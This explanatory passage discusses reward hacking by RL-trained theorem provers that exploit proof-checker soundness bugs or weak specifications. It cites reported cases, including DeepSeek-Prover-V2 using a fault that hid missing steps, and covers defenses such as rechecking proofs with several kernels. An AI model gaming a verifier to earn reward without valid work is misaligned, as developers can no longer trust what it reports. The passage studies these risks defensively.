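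A model rewarded for accepted proofs is also rewarded for exploiting errors in the checker. GRPO reinforces an exploit as strongly as a correct proof because both receive the same reward.

A soundness bug would be especially damaging for a model to learn to exploit, because a proof of falsehood can be used to derive every theorem in the training set, while a trick for one weak specification works only on that task. A model that used the bug consistently would earn full reward without producing any valid proofs.

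It would also be easy to detect, because the model could then prove both a statement and its negation. Developers who let their models attempt both, as AlphaProof's did, could treat any such pair of proofs as a warning.

None of the cases in this section shows a model learning to exploit a kernel bug during training, and the errors found in trained provers have been of other kinds. The smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used a fault that hid missing steps, and Tan's models exploited weak specifications. The kernel in DeepSeek's case and the verifier in Tan's were both working correctly.

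People found the soundness bugs in Rocq, and most of those in Lean, by directing a capable model to look for them. This shows that models can find such errors quickly, but not that they would do so while trying to prove theorems. The Collatz disproof is harder to classify because De Moura does not explain in his account what Kumar asked the model to do. The model could have been searching for bugs, or it could have found one while trying to settle the conjecture.

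Training might not lead to such exploits, because the bugs needed unusual, carefully built inputs and a reward for complete success alone gives no credit for partial progress. A model that never produces a working exploit by chance is not trained to develop one. This protection weakens as models improve, because a model that can reason its way to an exploit needs to succeed only once for training to reinforce it. The model may also have read about the bug, since public postmortems and test suites describe errors that older versions of Lean still contain.

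In the Xena Project post, Buzzard rejects as too simple the argument that soundness bugs and reward hacking together make Lean's acceptance of a proof nearly worthless. The known exploits need deliberately constructed input, and developers can recheck proofs with comparator and several up-to-date kernels. A false proof matters only if the first kernel accepts it, so developers could save time by running the slower checks only on accepted proofs, before giving the reward.

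Keeping the kernels up to date may be the harder part. Researchers often stay with one version of Lean to keep their results comparable. Bodla and Yang's 2026 audit, for example, used version 4.15.0, which is much older than any of these fixes.
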